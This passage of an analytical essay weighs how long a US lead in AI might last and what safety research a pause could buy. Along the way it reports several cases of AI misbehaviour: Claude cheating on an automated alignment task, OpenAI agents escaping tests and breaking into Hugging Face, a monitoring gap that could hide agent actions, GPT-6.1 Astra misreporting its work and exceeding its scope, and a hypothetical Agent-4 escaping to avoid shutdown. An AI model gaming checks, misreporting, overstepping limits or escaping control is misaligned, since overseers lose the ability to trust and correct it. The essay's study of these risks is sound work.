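| 9 to 1 | US and Chinese national compute (Parrack) | About 10 months |
| 16 to 1 | Top US labs and Chinese labs, with rented compute (IFP, per ChinaTalk) | 13 months |

The choice of ratio affects how much copying is needed to explain the performance of Chinese models. If 16 to 1 is the right comparison, these models are much better than China's hardware would predict, and something else must be closing about half the gap. IFP attributes this to distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs. If the right comparison is between individual labs, at 3.5 to 1, hardware alone predicts a lead of about six months, close to the one Epoch observes, which leaves much less for distillation to explain.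 The rule behind these predictions is only approximate.

China's compute supply could also shrink quickly. Nearly a quarter of it is remote access to computers abroad and another fifth is smuggled chips, according to IFP figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If China's side of the 9-to-1 ratio includes rented compute, losing all the rented compute would raise the ratio to about 12 to 1. By late November, the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between US and Chinese models could widen to nine months. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group expects China's longer-run position to depend on whether it can build a self-sufficient chip industry.

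As in *AI 2027*, the US would keep its compute advantage even if Chinese models became equally good. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many copies of its models. Parrack therefore regards compute as the real American advantage, and the few months of research lead as something the country can give up. His case also depends on how much research speeds up with extra compute, which is much harder to estimate than the number of chips.

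### How much progress a month contains

Even when a lead in months is measured perfectly, the capability gap it represents depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch's frontier trend of 14 points a year began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lead therefore equals about 8 points on the faster trend and 3.5 on the slower one.

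An intelligence explosion would make the difference far greater. The next table shows how long the progress made in a two-month lead would take at the pace of human research, for four of the progress multipliers in *AI 2027*. The last column also includes the half of AI progress that comes from more compute, assuming that half continues at its normal speed.

| Multiplier | Date in *AI 2027* | Algorithmic progress in two months | Overall progress in two months |
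| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Early 2026 | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| 4 | March 2027 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | June 2027 | 1 year 8 months | 11 months |
| 50 | September 2027 | 8 years 4 months | 4 years 3 months |

If AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 50, two months would bring more than eight years of progress at the human rate. A two-month lead then would be a much larger technical advantage than a seven-month lead in 2026. AI may already be having this effect on a small scale. CFR suggests that the gap with China could be widening because American companies are using AI to speed up work on their next models.

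Faster progress can also make the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps differ. Suppose the leader has spent the past two months working at a multiplier of 50, starting from the level the follower has just reached, and the follower works at a multiplier of 10. The backward-looking gap is two months, but the forward-looking gap is ten, because the follower has 100 months of algorithmic research to do and completes ten of them per calendar month, provided it can't copy the leader's results. A government that took the two-month figure as its lead would think it had a fifth of the time it actually had.

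## What safety work the time would buy

A lead is worth spending on safety only if researchers can use the extra months to make AI less dangerous. They could investigate a model they suspect of misbehaving, or retrain it so that people can read its reasoning, as the fictional company OpenBrain does with its Safer models in *AI 2027*. They could also improve the monitoring and security around existing models, or use AI systems to do alignment research. The alignment research may matter most because so few people work on it.

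These jobs take very different amounts of time. A company can tighten its network security in weeks, but Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote in 2025 that solving alignment definitively "could easily take many years". If it does, a seven-month lead won't be enough to finish the work, and the case for spending the lead on safety depends on how much a partial solution helps.

### Carlsmith's model

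The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, described a simple model of AI safety in a 2025 essay. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays within that range.

Carlsmith names three abilities that help to keep it there:

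- Safety progress extends the safety range, for example through better control of an AI's motivations or tighter limits on what it can do.
- Risk evaluation shows the developer where its frontier is and how far its safety range extends.
- Capability restraint holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the safety range.

He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime coats some surfaces. Touching the slime releases poison gas, but a heat lamp can melt it safely. The lamp represents safety progress, a weak flashlight represents risk evaluation, and waiting while the slime melts represents capability restraint. Spending a lead is a form of capability restraint, and it achieves little unless someone uses the time to make progress on safety.

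Carlsmith acknowledges that the model simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity and safety as yes-or-no. In practice, a developer would have to decide what probability of failure it could accept. Each developer also has its own safety range. If the United States uses its lead to work on safety and China catches up, China's AI will be equally powerful, but its safety range may be much shorter unless the United States shares what it has learned.

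### Half as long with each model

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this model to argue that racing undermines AI safety research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task.) If racing doubles the pace of AI development, each generation of AI spends half as long at the frontier before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. They therefore make less safety progress before AI reaches each new level of capability.

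Suppose researchers make *s* units of safety progress a month with the help of a given generation of AI models, which stays at the frontier for *t* months. Total progress is the sum of *s* × *t* over all generations. If three generations last six months each and their rates are 1, 2 and 4, the total is 42 units. If AI development goes twice as fast, each generation lasts three months and the total is 21 units.

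A common argument for speed is that alignment research needs frontier AI, both to study and to help with the work. A good answer is that a slower developer gets the same models later and can use each of them for longer. But this answer leaves out the follower, and a leader that slows down has that extra time only until its lead runs out.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, such as testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or hidden goals. Finding a danger is of little use to a company that can't stop because its rivals would overtake it. A lead therefore makes existing tests more valuable, even if no one develops better ones.

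Some of the necessary work isn't technical. Legislatures need time to debate laws, and governments to negotiate agreements. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that better AI could speed these processes up without limit. Even if AI researchers could do years of work in a month, a legislature would still have only a month for debate.

### When to spend the months

In the example above, seven extra months with the first generation would add 7 units of safety progress, while seven extra months with the third would add 28. This suggests saving the lead until AI assistants are very good. But better assistants may also be more dangerous, and their work may be harder to check. If researchers had to throw away three-quarters of what the third generation produced, the advantage of waiting would disappear.

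Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" between these problems, when AI systems are capable enough to transform safety work but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. He argues that a developer that can slow down for only a limited time should do so in this period. Earlier systems are less helpful, and using later ones means depending on AI that is capable of taking over.

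Carlsmith admits that the sweet spot might be short or might not exist. An AI good enough to transform safety research might also sabotage that research while doing its other work well, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

One reason to start earlier is that an early slowdown could give companies and governments practice at coordinating, which would make a later one easier. Carlsmith thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who plans to race ahead until disaster is close and slow down only at the last moment. Security work also has to come early because, as Parrack argues, the United States can't rely on its lead while rivals can steal its models. It is probably sensible to spend some of the lead early on security and monitoring, and to save most of it for when AI can do much of the alignment research.

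### Automated alignment researchers

AI can already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a loophole instead of doing what the user wants).

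Five Claude agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for cheating, and the method then ran for about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. The rules barred them from training a model to imitate a stronger one, so that any gains would come from the method itself.

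For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method shows no improvement on just one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

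Claude found methods that worked for all ten problems. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, the methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. They also improved results on benchmarks Claude had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers earned.

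As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is unfair to the humans, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's most striking figures are that Claude closed 85 percent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 percent, but these figures are for Claude's best methods and the average human idea. Claude's best method on deception performed only 20 percent better than the best human one.

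A leader would need today's AI to align its successor, and a smaller experiment came closer to that. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which probably inflated its score. Opus 4.8 was also only two points stronger on Epoch's index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent rate.

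Chen and colleagues found that Claude also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). It mostly resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but sometimes it tried to disguise forbidden training data. It usually revealed these plans in its written reasoning, which made them easier to catch. Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

The study's main limitation is that it covered only problems researchers already knew how to measure. An AI researcher can use a benchmark to check whether its method reduces sycophancy, but no benchmark exists for misbehaviour that nobody has noticed or that is so rare it almost never appears in tests.

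### Work that more chips can't hurry

Claude could try so many methods because each experiment was short. Five agents made about 150 attempts in two days, or about 30 each. Many of these could run at the same time, so more chips would have allowed more attempts.

Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to take longer. Some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only after an AI has worked by itself for days, and researchers might need many long runs to observe them reliably. If one round of experiments took two weeks and each round depended on the last, 30 rounds would take 60 weeks, about twice as long as a seven-month lead. More chips would allow more experiments in each round but wouldn't make the rounds shorter.

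A leader can still use its extra compute to speed up research somewhat. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes AI research about 1.9 times faster. If the same relationship held for safety research, doubling its speed would take about four times the compute. A government that moved most of its chips to safety work would therefore speed up that work by much less than it increased the compute.

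The strongest reason to want time as well as compute is that some alignment research has to happen in sequence. In *AI 2027*, a thousand copies of Safer-2 might check Safer-3 faster than one copy could, but they would all be useless if people had misjudged Safer-2.

Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed and finding short tests that predict the results of long ones. They worry that without such shortcuts, alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because researchers can usually detect gains in capability sooner than gains in alignment.

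### What OpenAI did with its pauses

The company pauses of 2026 give some idea of what safety work can be done in weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and paused it again in September after another escape.

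| Pause | What OpenAI stopped | Length | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Isolating research systems, testing their defences and expanding monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | Smaller training runs to check models' behaviour and the new safeguards |
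| Until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Having AI agents attack its defences, then fixing the weaknesses they found |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer work, most of which concerned containment. The company cut higher-risk experiments off from the internet and set up a system that monitors a model's internal activity as it works. Stronger AI systems investigate anything suspicious, and if staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the model. The monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use, and it will continue to need extra compute after the pause ends.

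OpenAI also applied its alignment training to more stages of development. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra, released in September, its most aligned model to date. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult hacking task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company credits several long-running research projects for the improvement, so two weeks of extra work can't explain all of it.

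The security work was unfinished. In September, after the summer pause, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause that followed, OpenAI's agents found further ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed the problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

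These pauses were voluntary. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Were the weeks too few?

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

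This looks like evidence that the summer pause was too short. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised Astra for staying within its authorised scope, but the next version was worse at this. Whatever the company had learned about keeping Astra within limits did not carry over reliably to a more capable model. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range had not extended as far as OpenAI needed.

But the pause was mainly for improving containment, so it wasn't much of a test of what the same time could do for alignment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, but that OpenAI was struggling to make a model persistent without also making it ignore limits. More weeks would help with this only if researchers used them to find out which part of the training caused the problem.

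Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause and will keep using the same underlying model for future versions. The tests revealed the problem before the public had the model. The episode shows that a few weeks of work did not make the next model reliably safe, but it is much weaker evidence about whether six months would.

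OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same week, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. Developers could also use the months of a lead to write and check one for every major run.

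### The case that it would take miracles

The MIRI researcher who found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending doubts that OpenBrain would get to do its safety work. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he argues that Agent-4 would foresee being shut down, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and would escape from its data centre as a precaution. Researchers could then spend months studying the copies they still had while escaped copies ran elsewhere.

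He also objects to how OpenBrain chooses its safer models. OpenBrain reads the models' thoughts and keeps the training methods that seem to work, which could favour models that are good at seeming safe. More time might make this worse, because each new round of selection is another chance for researchers to pick an unsafe model that looks safe.

He concedes that the ending isn't meant to be realistic, and he strongly favours slowing AI down. He thinks researchers are already doing useful alignment work on existing models, so they no longer need to rush ahead to find out what the dangers look like. He objects to starting so late with so little time, and he thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work.

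The best reply is to spend the lead earlier. Agent-4 may already be past Carlsmith's sweet spot. A company that slowed down with a weaker model could use it for alignment research without having to outwit it. This removes one very unlikely requirement, but officials would have to act on weaker evidence than what barely persuaded OpenBrain's committee.

Researchers can also reduce the risk of selecting models that only seem safe. Chen and colleagues kept some tests out of the selection process, and Claude's methods still did well on them. They also rejected methods that made a model better at recognising tests in their experiments with larger models. These precautions would fail against a model that could recognise every test, but they make it harder for a less capable model to pass by accident or by learning the tests' format.

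A slowdown does not have to solve alignment completely to be worthwhile. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. Extra time matters even if AI does all the alignment research, because the AI needs time to do it.

The MIRI researcher predicted that AI agents would try to escape, and in 2026 OpenAI's did, although they were trying to complete their tasks rather than avoid being shut down. He also expected that almost nobody except alignment researchers would care about such incidents, but OpenAI stopped training twice that year. Stopping for 11 days is much easier than giving up a two-month lead, though.

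## How large a lead is needed

A lead is large enough if it lasts at least as long as the safety work takes. A simple formula shows roughly how long a lead lasts, but nobody knows how long the work takes. Estimates of the required lead therefore rely on expert judgement and on mathematical models whose inputs are partly guesses.

### Turning a lead into time

As an illustration, the time available is:

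T = (G − M) / (r − s)

Here G is the lead in months of the follower's normal progress, M is the margin the leader wants to keep, r is the follower's pace and s is the leader's reduced pace. A pace of 1 means one month of normal progress per calendar month. The formula applies only if r is greater than s, because otherwise the lead never runs out. For a seven-month lead, it gives:

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Margin kept | Time available | Leader's progress in that time |
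| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (full halt) | 1 | None | 7 months | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0 | 1 | 2 months | 5 months | None |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 0 | 0.5 | None | 14 months | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | No limit | Continues at half speed |

Two of the rows without a margin give 14 months, but they are not equally safe. If the leader halts and the follower slows to half pace, researchers can spend all 14 months on the models they already have.

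The leader can choose s and M, but it can only estimate G and r. Published estimates of the US lead range from two to nine months. A government that believed its lead was seven months might halt for five, expecting to keep two in reserve. If its lead was really four months, it would end up a month behind.

Mistakes about the follower's pace matter more when the leader slows down than when it stops. If China progressed a quarter faster than expected, a full halt would last 5.6 months instead of seven, a loss of a fifth. A slowdown to half speed would last 9.3 months instead of 14, a loss of a third.

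The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it ignores that a follower that learns from the leader would slow down once the leader halts. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan chose the model's inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, so the example isn't independent evidence that a lead lasts twice as long as it looks.

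How much of its lead a country should keep depends on how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the case where both sides pause and puts the frontrunner's chance of winning at 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its advantage and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. An advantage equal to σ gives a 73 percent chance, and one twice as large gives 88 percent. A cautious leader would therefore keep more months of its lead in reserve when the technology is less predictable.

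A leader might also want a margin because falling behind could make it reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe development attracted participants when it offered a chance to catch up. Their general attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers accounted for race position and earlier play. Governments may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result suggests that a country that slows down for safety could abandon its caution as soon as it loses the lead.

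### Greenblatt's time budgets

Greenblatt's plans allow about ten years for safety work with international cooperation (Plan A), one to three years with US government backing (Plan B), and two to nine months for a leading company alone (Plan C). His subjective estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under a Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated safety effort. Time is only part of the reason for the difference, because Plan A also involves much more investment in safety and a slower, more controlled increase in AI capability.

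The US lead of six to eight months fits Greenblatt's range for a company acting alone (Plan C) and is shorter than any lead in his government plan (Plan B). A government that slowed all American companies in 2026 would have the authority Plan B assumes, but only about as much time as a company has under Plan C. To get a year or more, such as the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, it would have to widen the lead or count on China slowing down too.

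Plan C also has a more modest goal than solving alignment. The company uses its months to prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, in which AI systems take over the safety work. By the end, it needs to know how to make an AI trustworthy enough to continue the research, not how to align a superintelligence. It is much more plausible that seven months would be enough for that, although a mistake at the handoff could be very hard to correct.

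### How rivalry raises the lead required

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why a leader might need a large lead to be careful without losing the race. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

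A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means a team considers a rival's safe victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

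1. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of a safe victory, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.
2. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. It has no reason to overtake if the second amount is at least as large. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is therefore the safety level the leader chooses, up to a maximum of 1.

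With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's AI is safe with probability 0.5. If enmity rises to 1 and the lead stays the same, that probability drops to 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The lead required for full safety thus equals the enmity. Two companies that would be content to see each other win need only a small lead, while countries that regard defeat as almost as bad as a disaster need a large one. The model can't be used to convert this lead into months, but it implies that making defeat less bad has the same effect as enlarging the lead. Bova and colleagues study an agreement under which the winner donates part of its profits. By their formula, if the winner gave half its profits to causes that every team valued as much as its own profits, the effective enmity and the required lead would both halve.

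Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nobody knows how large the gap will be. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster under their formula is 67 percent for two teams with an enmity of 1. Halving the enmity cuts this to 42 percent. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 83 percent, because the leader's margin over the second team tends to be smaller.

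The risk for two teams falls from 67 to 50 percent if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Knowing that two teams are close makes the race more dangerous. But each team in this model makes only one decision and can't respond to what a rival does later, so the model is of limited use for judging a slowdown that lasts months.

### Racing ahead, then waiting for safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to top speed. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the risk never falls as that firm moves further above. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's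 grows.

In the pacing profile, the follower races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. It may go above the threshold because the extra profit is worth a short period of danger. Firms that are level and not too far above the threshold pause until safety catches up, then advance together at its speed. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, since a long wait would cost too much profit and still leave it exposed to disaster.

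This gives another way to estimate the lead required. If the leader is D months of progress above the threshold, and the threshold rises at *g* times the speed of racing, the leader has to wait D/*g* months for safety to catch up. A follower racing at full speed closes a lead of G months in G months, so the lead is large enough if G is greater than D/*g*. If *g* is one half, a leader three months above the threshold has to wait six months, and a seven-month lead is enough. With the same lead, a leader four months above the threshold would have to wait eight months, and the rival would catch up first.

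Whether firms slow down depends on the danger of racing. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold as an effective hazard λ. In their notation, α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is the rate at which they fall as its rival's capability grows. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

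| Effective hazard | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain pacing from a tie |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing isn't |

One of their examples shows how fragile restraint is in the middle range. The leader starts at the safety threshold and slows to the threshold's speed, while its rival races until they are level. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe. If it keeps racing, the leader's payoff from slowing down is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader refuse to slow down. Its willingness to spend the lead therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level.

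Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in the middle range. If a firm can keep its models secret for L months, it can race for that long and gain L × (1 − *g*) months before its rival responds. With a four-month lag and *g* at one-half, it gains two months. When the hazard can never rise above the upper cutoff, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag. Transparency doesn't help if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and if it is above the upper one, the firms can keep pacing even with a long lag.

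This seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge increases the danger. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use what they learn to punish a rival that speeds up, which the teams in Armstrong's model can't do. A slowdown lasting months is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, though Armstrong's may be a better guide to a final sprint that leaves no time to respond.

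In the newer model, safety also advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, which leaves out the main reason for spending a lead. If a pause let the leader move people and compute into safety work, *g* would rise, and Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. But in the version with secrecy, they assume that a model creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test show that this assumption is too optimistic.

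Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, a disaster harms both players equally regardless of who causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting. As a result, even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't slow the race, and a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss.

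The two papers differ on what waiting achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI is dangerous, so a leader removes danger by pausing. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy anyway and the loser gets almost nothing, so waiting protects nobody. For a real leader, the benefit of waiting depends largely on whether the follower's AI is already dangerous. If it is, the leader could pause for all seven months of its lead and still leave much of the risk in place.

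A larger lead isn't always better. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when technological dominance is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The follower must be close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise.

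### Are a few months enough?

Anyone estimating how much a given lead would reduce risk has to assume how much safety researchers can produce in a month. Gan assumes that each month of safety research at its normal rate cuts all later danger by about 8 percent, or about 64 percent over a year. He chose this rate so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the figures in the AI Futures Project's illustration.

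The next table applies Gan's formula to other pauses and to safety research that is half or twice as productive. Each pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. The calculation leaves out the follower and any growth in compute during the pause.

| Length of pause | Risk if research is half as productive | Risk at Gan's rate | Risk if research is twice as productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
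| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 months | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 7 months | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| 12 months | 57% | 40% | 17% |
| 24 months | 41% | 18% | 4% |

At Gan's rate, a seven-month pause greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe but leaves it slightly above 50%. Doubling the productivity of the research helps about as much as doubling the length of the pause. A two-month lead, like the one in *AI 2027*, makes little difference in any column.

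The result also depends on whether Chinese AI can still cause a catastrophe after American AI has been made safe. When Gan includes a racing follower, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the global risk from 80 to 29 percent. But this assumes that the danger ends in both countries once one of them has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country can defend against the other's AI. If the danger in each country instead lasts until that country reaches this level itself, the risk is 79 percent even after both countries pause for 24 months.

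In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that slowing down also exposes people to each generation of dangerous models for longer. If researchers learned nothing useful in that time, delay could increase the total risk.

The best time to pause depends on how long the results stay useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when to begin a 12-month pause in an 18-month period of rapid progress. If everything researchers learn remains useful, the best time is immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive during that period. If only half does, the best time is after about two months, or nine if productivity also triples. This supports slowing down early if today's methods will work on much stronger models, and later if they won't.

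For a few months to be enough, AI would have to do most of the research. A job that would take human researchers ten years would have to go 17 times faster to fit into seven months, and 60 times faster to fit into two. Almost none of the work could depend on slow experiments that have to be run one after another. If a tenth of a ten-year job couldn't be sped up, that part alone would take a year.

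Researchers would also have to be able to tell whether a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is safe after seven months of work, and that the final test passes every safe model and a fifth of unsafe ones. A model that passes still has a one in six chance of being unsafe. With more time, researchers could build a better test, but a leader whose rival is about to catch up may decide that the existing test is good enough.

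Gan's formula counts partial progress, but alignment may not work that way. If safety depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, months of work could achieve very little without it. Anthropic's alignment researchers think a definitive solution could easily take many years. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only a few months to produce a model it can trust, though both timelines could be wrong.

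As an illustration, suppose the work takes somewhere between one month and ten years, and that every doubling within this range is equally likely. The chance that T months is enough is then ln T / ln 120:

| Time available | Chance that it is enough |
| --- | --- |
| 2 months | 14% |
| 7 months | 41% |
| 14 months | 55% |
| 24 months | 66% |

Each doubling of the time adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of success. On these assumptions, a seven-month lead gives a substantial chance of success, but one below 50%. Fourteen months would raise it to slightly above 50%.

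Planning around a fixed number of months is risky because the lead runs out on roughly the same date whether or not the research has succeeded, and researchers may not discover until month six that they need two more years. A government could reduce this risk by deciding beforehand what evidence it would require to speed up again. It would also have to decide what to do if the lead ran out before it had that evidence, so any negotiations with China would have to start at the beginning of the slowdown.

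## How theft and copying shrink the lead

The calculations so far mostly assume that China catches up through its own research. Chinese companies and spies can also take the results of American research, which is cheaper and sometimes much faster. Copying the leader's best model on the first day of a pause would erase a lead that should have lasted months.

A lead can drain away in four ways:

| What the follower takes | What it gains | How fast | What it still lacks |
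| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The finished model | Hours to copy, longer to run well | Compute to run many copies and train a successor |
| Secret research methods | Knowledge of what works | Months, since it has to train its own model | The leader's trained model and compute |
| Model outputs (distillation) | Selected skills, such as coding | Weeks to months | Other skills, and anything the leader hasn't released |
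| Ideas and data from papers, staff and suppliers | Cheaper research | Months to years | Whatever the leader keeps secret |

ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader.

The measured lead already reflects most copying. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, even after Chinese companies have read American papers and trained on the outputs of American models, so subtracting distillation from the seven months would count it twice. But a theft of the latest weights could remove the whole lead at once.

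### Methods and ideas

A follower that steals a method can skip the experiments that led to it, but it still has to train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. Chinese companies don't seem to avoid much experimentation by copying, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI doubts that methods gained this way could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

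Secret methods are easier to steal than model weights, and the theft is harder to notice. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have probably been stealing these methods for years, yet China is still six months behind in mid-2026. Russia steals them too but benefits little because it has no major AI project.

Ideas also spread without theft, as researchers publish papers, change jobs and talk at parties. Suppliers spread training materials too. ChinaTalk describes how frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for training a model), which suppliers often sell to more buyers for far less some months later. Companies can also copy each other's choice of what to build. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

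This kind of progress can be very fast. The online post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level might fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in about eight months. One commenter estimated a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall from some of the same data, and thought even that overstated the progress. At 16-fold, the follower would need 12 months.

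### The theft of Agent-2

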